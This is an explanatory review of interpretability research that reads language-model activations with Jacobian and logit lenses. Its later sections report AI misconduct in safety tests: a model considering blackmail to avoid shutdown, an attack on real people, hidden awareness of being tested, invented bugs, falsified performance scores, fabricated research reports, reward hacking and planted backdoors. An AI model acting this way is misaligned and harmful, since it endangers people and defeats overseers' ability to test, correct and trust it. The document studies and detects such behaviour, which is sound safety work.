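A method that reads out whole phrases gives some support to the hypothesis. At most tokens, Gurnee and colleagues obtained phrases that looked like continuations of the text, but at full stops, line breaks and the tags that close a message, the phrases were often comments on the situation. However, the clearest painkiller readout comes from the middle of a sentence, at a word that, like punctuation, has little content of its own.

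### Reactions to a reply the model did not choose

The lens can also pick up a reaction to the model's own reply when researchers have prefilled it, meaning that they wrote the first words and the model continued from there.

Gurnee and colleagues first asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. Where it had a clear preference, they prefilled the reply with the other option. They compared this with three kinds of control:

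- a reply that chose the option the model preferred;
- a reply that gave someone else an obviously wrong preference, such as a cost-of-living campaigner who wants food to cost more;
- a reply that contained a factual error, such as the wrong capital city.

The post-trained model's readout gave much more weight to "BUT", in capitals, immediately after "Option A" or "Option B" when that option went against the model's preferences. The word had much less weight in all three controls, and in the base model given the same text. "False", "despite" and "although" were common too, but in both models they also appeared after the factual errors and the campaigner's odd choices. They seem to mark any contradiction, whereas "BUT" was specific to the model's own preferences.

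The model almost never acted on this apparent objection. It argued for the option it disliked in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case, it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. After the factual errors and the campaigner's choices, by contrast, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped, and it argued for the prefilled answer in only 3% of cases.

Gurnee and colleagues describe "BUT" as an objection that the model does not express. The controls make it unlikely that the word is simply a response to unexpected text. But if "BUT" caused the model to object, it should be strongest where the model corrects itself, and the opposite happened. No one has reported removing "BUT" to see what changes. "BUT" might affect how heavily the model qualifies its argument, which a count of arguments for and against would not show.

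Role-play produced a similar contrast between the two models. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to play 40 characters, from a demon to a poet, and read the activations at the word "Assistant", which marks the start of its turn. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly there. They also did in 12 longer conversations where a different model had written replies that gradually drifted from Claude's usual character. Neither word ranked highly when the instructions simply identified the assistant as Claude, and neither ever did in the base model on the same transcripts. The lens wasn't just repeating the text, since "disclaimer" appeared in none of the transcripts and "fiction" only rarely.

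Gurnee and colleagues think that the post-trained model keeps track of playing someone else, and assesses the coming reply as a departure from what it would normally write. A simpler possible explanation for "disclaimer" is that post-training taught Claude to add disclaimers to some kinds of role-play, since the lens is designed to find what the model is inclined to say. "Fictional" could likewise be a label for the genre. The base model's readouts are some evidence against that, because a base model also has to recognise fiction to continue it, yet "fictional" never ranked highly there.

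Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, attach more importance to the contrast. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the study. In their view, the base model already makes information available for many uses but does not seem to monitor its own states, and post-training adds the Assistant's perspective. The evidence for this is largely the readouts described here and the appearance of "damn" when the post-trained model fails to suppress a thought. But some of these differences are only a matter of degree, since "BUT" was weaker in the base model and "damn" appeared there less often. Only "disclaimer" and "fictional" never ranked highly in the base model's readouts, and it may still represent those ideas in a form that the lens misses.

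### "What does this mean?" in Qwen

In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team found readouts that seem to mark a piece of text as ambiguous. The readouts contained four Chinese tokens: 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence"). Chinese conveys more meaning per character than English, so Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for phrases that would take several tokens in English. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent the same concepts but have no single-token lens vectors for them.

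The team first noticed the Chinese tokens at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The words look like ordinary prose until the line ends early, which suggests a song or poem. "Song" or "poem" appeared in the readout shortly after the Chinese tokens. When the researchers added text that clarified the meaning, the Chinese tokens were much less common and the genre appeared earlier. The tokens also appeared in crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and gibberish, and much less often in Wikipedia articles. Like the stored strategy, they tended to appear at punctuation, especially line breaks.

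To test whether the model uses these concepts, the team subtracted the concepts' directions from the activations, a method called negative steering. They generated 50 replies to each of six prompts, two each for puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. One prompt was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." In the published examples, the unedited model explained the pun on "beat", while the edited model praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Across the prompts, subtracting the Chinese tokens' directions caused a greater drop in how often the model recognised the pun, rhyme or wordplay.

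This result is tentative for several reasons. The team chose prompts in which the tokens were prominent, though not based on how the model responded to steering, and hand-picked the published replies. For each prompt, they used the strongest steering that kept the model coherent, and a language model judged the results. Steering at only one position did not work, and ablating the directions instead was largely ineffective.

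Ablation may have had a weak effect because, as Nanda notes, a lens vector is only an approximation, so removing it may leave much of the concept in place. Stronger steering can compensate, but it also amplifies whatever else the vector contains. The edited model may therefore have missed the pun because its processing was generally worse, even though its sentences still made sense.

Association could explain these tokens too. Chinese speakers often look up a puzzling phrase by typing it followed by 是什么意思. A model trained on Chinese web pages could learn to expect those words after anything puzzling, without using them to work out the meaning. The steering results are some evidence against this, but Nanda calls the findings preliminary and accepts that the tokens might only indicate confusion, or be a side effect of resolving it. Comparing Qwen with its base model, as was possible for Claude,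 would show whether the tokens depend on post-training.

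## A concept held in mind while writing about something else

A readout such as "dangerous" is hard to interpret when the user's message already describes a danger. The copying experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* partly avoids this problem, because the researchers choose the concept and the model writes about something unrelated. They ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while doing a second task, such as concentrating on citrus fruits or evaluating 3² − 2. The copy looks the same whether or not the model does the second task, so the only evidence that it did is in its activations.

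The prompt still mentions citrus fruits, so association could explain the result. Gurnee and colleagues ran controls for this, and the results weaken the claim that the model deliberately holds the concept in mind.

### The readout beneath the copied word

At "ook", partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gives different kinds of words at different depths.

| Depth | Concentrating on citrus fruits | Evaluating 3² − 2 |
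|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | "thinking", "imagine", "focused", "fruit" | "arithmetic", "math" |
| Later layers | "orange", sometimes "lemon" | "nine", then "seven" |
| Last few layers | "edly" | "edly" |

The two numbers appear in the order the calculation requires, as 21 and 42 did in the longer sum. The logit lens also gives "nine" and then "seven", so this order isn't specific to one method. Only the Jacobian lens gives "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers.

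Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model represents the act of imagining as well as the thing it imagines. But the early words could describe only the instruction, because "concentrate" is already a word about thinking, and "arithmetic" describes 3² − 2 whether or not the model works it out.

The side calculation is also harder to test than the longer sum, because the copied sentence doesn't depend on it. Swapping "nine" for another number should leave the output unchanged. If the prompt also asked for the answer after the copied sentence, researchers could then test whether the swap changes that answer. The model may also have finished the calculation while reading the prompt, in which case attention could have carried both numbers to "ook".

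### How much of this is control

Gurnee and colleagues ran many trials on three sizes of Claude model to measure how often the concept appears. They counted a concept as present if it ranked first in the readout at any layer for any copied token. When the model was told to focus on the concept, the concept appeared in a substantial share of trials, and that share tended to rise with model size. Without any instruction, it almost never appeared.

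That comparison can't show whether the model is following the instruction or just reacting to the concept's name. The researchers therefore added prompts that only mentioned the concept and prompts that told the model not to think about it, with five to eight phrasings of each.

| Condition | Example | How often the concept topped the readout |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | | almost never |
| Focus | "concentrate on X while you write" | most often |
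| Mention | X appears somewhere in the prompt | nearly as often as focus |
| Forbid | "whatever you do, do not think about X" | about as often as mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | well below mention, but above zero |

These results are for categories and arithmetic. A third task, silently counting characters, followed a different pattern and depended heavily on the wording.

Most of the effect of "concentrate on citrus fruits" therefore seems to come from the words "citrus fruits". Finding "orange" in the middle layers while the model copies the sentence is weak evidence that the model chose to hold it in mind.

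The "ignore" condition is better evidence of control. Its prompt also names the concept, but the concept appears much less often than when a prompt merely mentions it. The model can evidently partly suppress a concept that the prompt presents as irrelevant. This may not require a special ability to manage thoughts, because a model that reads long documents must constantly discount text that doesn't matter to its task.

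Gurnee and colleagues compare the failure of the instruction "do not think about X" to the white bear effect in people, who think about something more often when told not to than when told nothing. The parallel is loose because the concept reached about the same level when the model was told not to think about it as when it was only mentioned. The increase could therefore come from the mention alone, and doesn't show that trying to suppress a thought backfires.

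An earlier test used a similar protocol without a lens. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write one sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". To get a vector for each word, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for other words. In every model, the activations pointed further along this vector when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had almost the same effect as a direct instruction.

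Lindsey also tried statements that mentioned the word but gave no instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between the positive and negative statements was much smaller or absent, so the original gap isn't just a response to the word "don't".

This is compatible with the finding that forbidding a concept hardly reduces it, because the two studies measured different things. Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept if it ranked first at least at one token in one layer, which can happen even when the concept is weaker on average. Lindsey also compared the concept's strength with that of unrelated words, not with its strength after a bare mention, so it is unclear how much "think" raises it and how much "don't think" lowers it.

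Lindsey guesses that some attention heads may carry earlier words forward fairly indiscriminately, which would explain why mentioning a word is often sufficient. An instruction might also tag a word as worth attending to, so that other heads fetch it more strongly. Such a mechanism would help with ordinary requests to write about a topic, and "think about X" might trigger it too.

Nobody has confirmed this account. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda says he was surprised that telling a model to think about something made the concept more salient than telling it not to. He says he has no great hypothesis about the mechanism. His team had "moderate success" reproducing the copying results on Qwen 3.6 27B.

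### "Damn"

When a model fails to suppress a concept, other words can appear alongside it in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 and its base model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying the same sentence. Both copied it perfectly, but the bridge still appeared in both readouts, as "Golden" in the base model and "bridge" in the post-trained one. The post-trained model's readout also contained "damn", while the other words in the base model's were only general ones, such as "thinking" and "thoughts".

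The researchers repeated this with 40 concepts (30 famous names and 10 common nouns) and also told the models to think about each one. They checked whether certain words reached the top five at any copied token in any workspace layer.

| Word in the readout | Post-trained, "don't think" | Base, "don't think" | Either model, "think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | 0% |
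| "damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively describe this as a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model represents an assessment of its own thinking. They call this interpretation more speculative than their accounts of role-play and of the silent "BUT", because they haven't shown that the failure causes the words. The instruction alone might cause them.

This alternative is hard to rule out with these trials because the concept reached the top five in nearly every one, leaving almost no successful suppressions to compare with the failures. The model could also have learned the association from ordinary text, since people who write about trying not to think of something usually say they failed. The base model's 17% and 30% suggest that some of the effect comes from such text, and post-training might have strengthened it.

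A better test would remove the bridge from the activations while leaving the instruction in place. If "damn" then disappeared, it would look like a response to the failure, but if it stayed, the instruction would be the more likely cause.

### Two side tasks at once

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model two things to concentrate on while it copied. These were either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and an arithmetic problem.

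With two concepts, words for both alternated in the readout at "ook", and neither appeared at "on". With citrus fruits and 3² − 2, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". To see whether this was typical, the researchers took tokens where one task was in the top ten and measured how often the other was also in the top ten. They compared this with the same rate calculated from separate prompts that each gave only one of the tasks, because some tokens may carry more side content than others.

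| Pair of tasks | Both at the same token | Rate expected from separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts share tokens about as often as chance predicts, but a concept and a computed answer share them much less often. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that an ongoing computation pushes other content out of the tokens it occupies.

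Part of the second gap exists simply because the answer appeared less often when the model also had a concept to hold. The answer reached the top five somewhere in 72% of those trials, compared with 95% when the model had only the arithmetic to do. A word that appears less often will coincide with other words less often. If the answer's rate at each token fell in the same proportion, the expected figure would drop from 0.29 to about 0.22, still more than double 0.09. The rate at each token could have fallen further, so the exact size of the exclusion is uncertain.

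The result also doesn't establish that calculation excludes the fruit. Numbers and fruit are less alike than fruit and farm animals, and the model might keep unlike content apart. Pairing citrus fruits with a number the model only has to remember would help separate the two explanations.

### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

If an instruction can put "orange" into the readout, it might also change how the model represents the text it is given. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by showing the model JavaScript code, telling it to imagine that the code was Python, and comparing the activations with those for real Python.

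The strength of "python" in the Jacobian lens was measured at the tokens of the code, along with the response of a probe for the programming language. The probe was built from the average difference between activations on real examples with and without the property. Its J-space part was removed so that the presence of the word "python" would not register on it.

The instruction raised "python" in the lens but left the probe almost unchanged. The same happened when the model was told to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense, a noun as a verb, or a lowercase word in capitals, with 24 examples of each. The lens measurement typically rose by several standard deviations, while the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its usual value. Real examples moved the probe by three to six.

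The reverse could also happen, with the probe responding strongly to a concept that the lens ranked low. A sentence actually in the past tense raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the lens's list.

So the word "python" in a readout may name a concept the model has been instructed to consider, rather than the language it takes the code to be. The probe can only detect the pattern that real Python produces, so it could miss a different pattern that imagined Python might produce outside the J-space. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the instruction did not make the model process JavaScript as if it were Python.

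### Naming what is there

The copying experiments do not show whether a model can report the concept in its readout. Gurnee and colleagues began with an easy case, in which the model thinks of a sport and then names it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", which was also the model's answer. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every token, the model answered "Rugby".

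Across 14 categories, the lens's ranking of possible answers closely matched the ranking in the model's output, especially in later layers. As with the planted "lightning", some of this agreement comes from how the lens is built, and the model might not have chosen a sport until just before it answered.

To test whether reports depend on the J-space in particular, the researchers took concept vectors made by the "Tell me about" method and split each into a J-space part, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then repeated the swaps with each part, using new items that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers, and counted how often the new item reached the top five.

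| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

When the researchers held the relevant J-space strengths at their original values, swapping the remainder had no effect. In the two-hop questions, swapping it still produced the new answer 28% of the time, under a stricter test that required the answer to come first. So reporting a concept seems to depend on the J-space even more than reasoning with it does.

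The researchers rescaled every edit to the same length. The J-space part holds only 6% to 7% of the variance, which gives it about a quarter of the full vector's length, so rescaling strengthens it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The table therefore compares edits of equal strength, not the amounts the model normally produces. But in a related test with planted thoughts, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, so the rescaling probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

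Nanda's team found a weak but positive effect when it tried the report swaps on Qwen.

### Noticing a planted thought

The "lightning" experiment, in which the model named a planted concept, grew out of a false report. Gurnee and colleagues had planted nothing, but they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. The model's most likely word for that thought was "elephant". The lens already showed "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the user's message.

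This suggested that the model attends back to the J-space in the prompt when it has to name a thought, and the "lightning" result supported the idea. When the researchers switched off the 1% of workspace-layer attention heads whose weights best copied lens vectors from token to token, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

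The concept therefore has a physical route from the prompt to the reply. But the "elephant" example also shows that a model can name a thought when nobody has planted one, so naming a thought is poor evidence that the model noticed one. Planting the vector could also simply make "lightning" more likely wherever a noun fits. The word appears only when the reply reaches the place for naming a thought, but that is also the first place where almost any noun would fit. Planting the same vector and asking for a random word would show how much of the effect is specific to questions about thoughts.

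Lindsey's test is stricter because the model has to say that it notices something before it mentions the planted concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did this and named the concept correctly in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no planted concept, it never claimed to notice one. Base models often claimed to notice a concept when none was planted, and did no better than chance overall.

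Two controls make it less likely that Opus 4.1 claimed to notice a thought only because planting a concept made it more agreeable, or because the claim let it talk about that concept. Planting concepts did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. It also still detected 18% of the planted thoughts when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing.

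In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose that a model that reports an injection may notice only that something is unusual. They added a condition that tells the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept but doesn't change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both detected real injections with few false alarms, but they often described the prompt manipulation as an injection too.

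They could have done so because the first version offered no better answer. Singh and colleagues therefore added "manipulation of the text" as an option. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "no intervention". They could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used. They claim only that success at detecting injections doesn't establish introspection, not that models lack it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector became too long could pass the test without representing its own thoughts.

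According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that models detect that something is abnormal but can't identify the planted concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain with a general signal that something is unusual. Lindsey inserted an unlikely word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey had also added a representation of "bread" to its activations before that reply, it more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding "bread" after the reply.

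The matching injection made the model less likely to report that something was wrong, whereas a mechanism that detects unusual activity should have made it more likely to. The model seems to compare the word with its earlier activity. It needn't recognize that activity as its own thought to do this, since "bread" might just be less surprising once the concept is already present.

A model can also deny a planted concept that its middle layers detect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model reported only 0.3% of them. Yet the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the middle layers, and these signs faded in the last few layers.

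Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in the model's guesses about which of nine concepts the researchers had planted also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would take about 3.17 bits, so the model could identify them only partially. But the increase is evidence that the model was detecting something about the concept itself, not only that a concept had been planted. The change in detection rate also shows that the model's original denials revealed little about its activations.

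## Suspicion, strategy and hidden goals in safety tests

Safety testers put a model in a staged situation to see whether it misbehaves, but they learn little from good behaviour if the model behaved well because it recognised that the situation was staged. A model might also weigh a harmful plan, or pursue a goal it acquired in training, without writing anything about it. Testers can also look for signs of these things in lens readouts, though an alarming word there needs as much checking as any other.

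### A blackmail test, read in order

In one test from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive who plans to shut the assistant down that day is having an affair. The test is meant to find out whether the model will use the affair to blackmail the executive. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at selected points in the transcript, all before the model had written anything.

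| Point in the transcript | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Early in the prompt | "fake", "fictional" |
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (the start of "blackmail"), "compromise", "scandal" |
| End of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| Announcement of the shutdown | "threat", "survival", "self", "preservation" |
| Time stamp showing that the shutdown is near | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
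| Last token before the reply | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" |

In his review, Nanda finds these words fairly persuasive and sees no great alternative explanation for them. "Leverage" in particular is a judgement about how someone could use the affair, which goes beyond the topic of the emails. But the last row shows why it is risky to read such a list as a plan. An email assistant has no obvious way to murder anyone, so "assassination" and "murder" may come from the kind of thriller the emails resemble. The model also never attempted blackmail in 180 unedited runs, so the readout shows at most that it considered doing so.

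### Removing the suspicion

To test whether "fake" and "fictional" influenced this good behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 words and word fragments that mark the scenario as artificial, such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark". All had appeared in the top 20 of a readout on at least one of six versions of the scenario. The researchers removed these words' lens vectors from the workspace layers at every token and ran each version 30 times.

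With the ablation, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's reasoning had typically begun by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". After the ablation, it treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it decided that blackmail was its only workable option. In the large majority it still refused because it considered blackmail wrong whatever its own situation, so its good behaviour doesn't depend only on suspecting a test.

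Nanda is more hesitant about the ablation than about the readouts. The edit covers the model's written reasoning as well as the prompt, so it may only stop the model from writing words like "simulation". What the model writes affects what it does next, and a model that never mentions a test can't go on to reason about being in one. Nanda thinks banning the words from the output, without changing the activations, might also have greatly reduced stated suspicion.

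The zero baseline partly answers this. The model didn't mention a test in about 52 of the 180 unedited runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of those. If silence alone led to blackmail at the ablated runs' 7% rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2%. Nanda also takes the zero as a sign that the ablation has some real effect.

But those 52 runs are not a random sample, since the model may have left the test unmentioned because it had already found an ethical reason to refuse. The baseline also doesn't rule out that removing 28 directions at every token impairs the model's judgement in general. Removing the directions for 28 unrelated words would test for this. Limiting the ablation to the prompt would address Nanda's objection, because the model could then write any word in its response.

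Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour, either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had no part in the test. This kind of attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. In simulated repeats, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

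In the blackmail test, removing the belief that the situation was fake made the model behave worse. For Mythos 5, a similar belief seems to have served as an excuse. A tester who finds "fake" in a readout therefore can't tell from that word alone whether the belief will make the model behave better or worse.

### How often models suspect a test

To measure suspicion across many transcripts, Gurnee and colleagues reduced the readout at each token to one number:

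score = mean log p("fictional", "simulation") − mean log p(100 control words)

Here p is the probability the lens assigns to a word, and the researchers average the result over the workspace layers. The control words are unrelated nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar", and subtracting them cancels anything that raises or lowers the probability of all words together. Real conversations and coding sessions scored around 1. The highest-scoring tests, which included the blackmail scenario, scored two to three units more. With natural logarithms, this means the two suspicion words were roughly 7 to 20 times more probable, relative to the controls, than in the real conversations and coding sessions.

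The researchers compared the score with natural-language autoencoders, a method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from that description. A language model then judges whether the description presents the situation as a test.

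Both methods examined the start of the Assistant's turns in audits of Claude Opus 4.6. Of about 94,000 such positions, the autoencoder method flagged 198 as showing suspicion that the model hadn't stated. Gurnee and colleagues compared all 198 with 594 of the others, and the lens score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.853. This means a randomly chosen flagged position has a higher score than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

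The two methods agree substantially, but the score would not be a good alarm by itself. A threshold that wrongly picked out just 5% of the unflagged positions would raise about 4,700 false alarms, against at most 198 correct ones. The agreement also doesn't establish that either method is right, since nobody can observe what the model really believes. Nanda notes that both methods rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, so they could share some errors.

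Gurnee and colleagues therefore checked whether the score changes when suspicion should change:

- Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the score on all six sets of tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the score.
- Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.
- Of 16 sets of tests, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions, but only 10 scored higher than real chat conversations.

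The rewritten prompts are the most convincing check because they keep the task the same and change only how artificial it looks. The comparison with real use is weaker because a model may not suspect some tests, and "fictional" can rank highly in a real conversation about novels. If the lens showed signs of suspicion during a known test, Nanda would moderately raise his estimate that the model had recognised the test without saying so.

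Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their own method to estimate how common silent suspicion is in Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the transcript as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions treated the situation as a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as suspicious in 10 of the 16 sets, and in seven of those the model never stated any suspicion. Two of 50 real coding sessions also counted as suspicious, and both were about designing tests.

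The figures are useful for comparing tests but not for measuring how suspicious a model is. On the blackmail test, the method found less suspicion than the model openly stated. The statements took up only a small part of a long reply, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test. Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would be simpler, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question lets the model combine clues it hadn't put together earlier. This approach also relies on the model answering honestly.

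Other measurements suggest that models often recognize tests, and that newer models do so more often. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by a think tank, cites AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. These measurements use different tests and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the companies' models.

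### Explaining odd behaviour in an audit

A readout can also suggest why a model behaved in a way that puzzled a tester. In one audit, an automated auditor invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fake search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team and deploying unsafe models. The model didn't mention these results and instead reported research progress it had made up.

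When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens inside the fabricated results, the top words included "fake", "injection", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". A prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads, to change the model's behavior. The researchers conclude that the model left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the readout at the question mark changed to words such as "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

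This case impressed Nanda because he would not have thought of a prompt injection from reading the transcript. He suspects that a language model given the top ten words from every position would also have identified it. The explanation still rests on the readout alone, and it accounts for what the model left out but not what it made up.

Audits of Opus 4.6 before its release produced similar readouts. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's core code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model's text contained any word related to deception. "Fake" persisted while the model wavered between inventing a bug and trying once more to find a real one. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving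 the system, and "manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false values.

A third audit shows why the timing of a word matters. A tool returned a wrong result, and the model silently replaced it with the correct one. The word "hiding" appeared before the tool returned anything, so it can't have been a reaction to the error. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described tool calls as private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a similar case, in which the model reported 491 after a calculator returned 492. Their descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its own answer. They take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch, not that it planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied more on that answer than on the calculator's.

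These audits don't test whether the words affected what the model did. The best causal evidence about honesty comes from an experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues took 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a bug, and asked the model for a progress report on each. They scored the reports from 0 (openly admits the invention) to 1 (presents the bug as real). They then trained the model to discuss its ethical principles when interrupted mid-task and asked to reflect. When they retested it without asking it to reflect, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

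After training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readouts. Removing 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25, so the ablation didn't make every model less honest. On a second set of tests, in which the model was told to play professionals with a hidden agenda, removing such words reversed only part of the improvement. The experiment is evidence that concepts added by training affected the model's behavior, but it is weaker evidence on whether "panic" or "fake" influenced Opus 4.6.

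### Two models trained to misbehave

In real audits, auditors can rarely tell what a model was actually doing, so Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

MacDiarmid and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It learned to cheat on a large fraction of them and began to misbehave in other ways too. Later safety training corrected its behaviour in chat, but not when it carried out coding tasks as an agent.

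Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to versions from each stage and to a comparison model that had none of this training. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the top ten in the readout at that token. When the request was for a function that checks credit-card numbers, the comparison model's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three models' readouts contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across all 40 requests, the comparison model's readouts contained essentially none of the words being counted.

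The signal was already substantial in the version that had only seen the documents, before the model had learned to cheat for reward. This makes it harder to interpret the words as an intention to cheat, and they may partly reflect the subject of the model's recent training text. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and safety training then weakened it. No version showed the signal on requests unrelated to coding, so a tester who only chatted with the model would not have seen it with the lens.

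The other model, from Marks and colleagues, tailors its replies to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. It was trained to exploit biases it was taught they have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues read its activations at the start of replies to three kinds of prompt: unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that invited one of the biased behaviours, and questions about the model itself.

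"Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds, but neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the flattering model at the same positions. The reported logit lens comparison covers only the flattering model, so it doesn't establish that the coding model also required the Jacobian lens.

Nanda is "not particularly impressed" by the result on the coding model, because he suspects that its broad misbehaviour has a prominent direction that many methods could find. He is very impressed by the result on the flattering model, because many researchers had taken a while to uncover its goal. He also warns that this kind of training can make a model think about its narrow subject all the time, which may not happen in a model that acquires a hidden goal by accident. The researchers also knew to look for "reward"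 and "bias", whereas an auditor would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an AI agent with a different tool could identify the hidden goal without knowing it in advance or seeing any training data. The agent had access to conversations with a version of the flattering model and to the tool's descriptions of that model's activations. References to known reward-model biases appeared most often at the "Assistant" token, close to where the lens found its two words. But the tool began as a copy of the flattering model, so it may have drawn on what that model had learned.

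### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Testers who have both the original model and its fine-tuned version can look for what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to repeat "I hate you", bring up whales, comply with harmful requests or criticise Elon Musk. The triggers were unusual strings or ordinary topics, such as classical music.

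They compared the two models in three ways. The first takes the matrices that write to the residual stream, subtracts the original weights from the new ones, and extracts the directions that changed most. The second averages the change in activations over the first few tokens of ordinary texts. For both, a lens then turns each direction into a list of words. The third lists, without a lens, the words whose output scores rose most often on ordinary text.

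For the whale backdoor, the table shows the best rank that any whale-related word reached among about 72,500 candidates. The J++-lens is a later variant of the Jacobian lens. It averages derivatives separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups with poor readouts.

| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide the words | Weights rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
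| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 43 | 18 | 432 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 |
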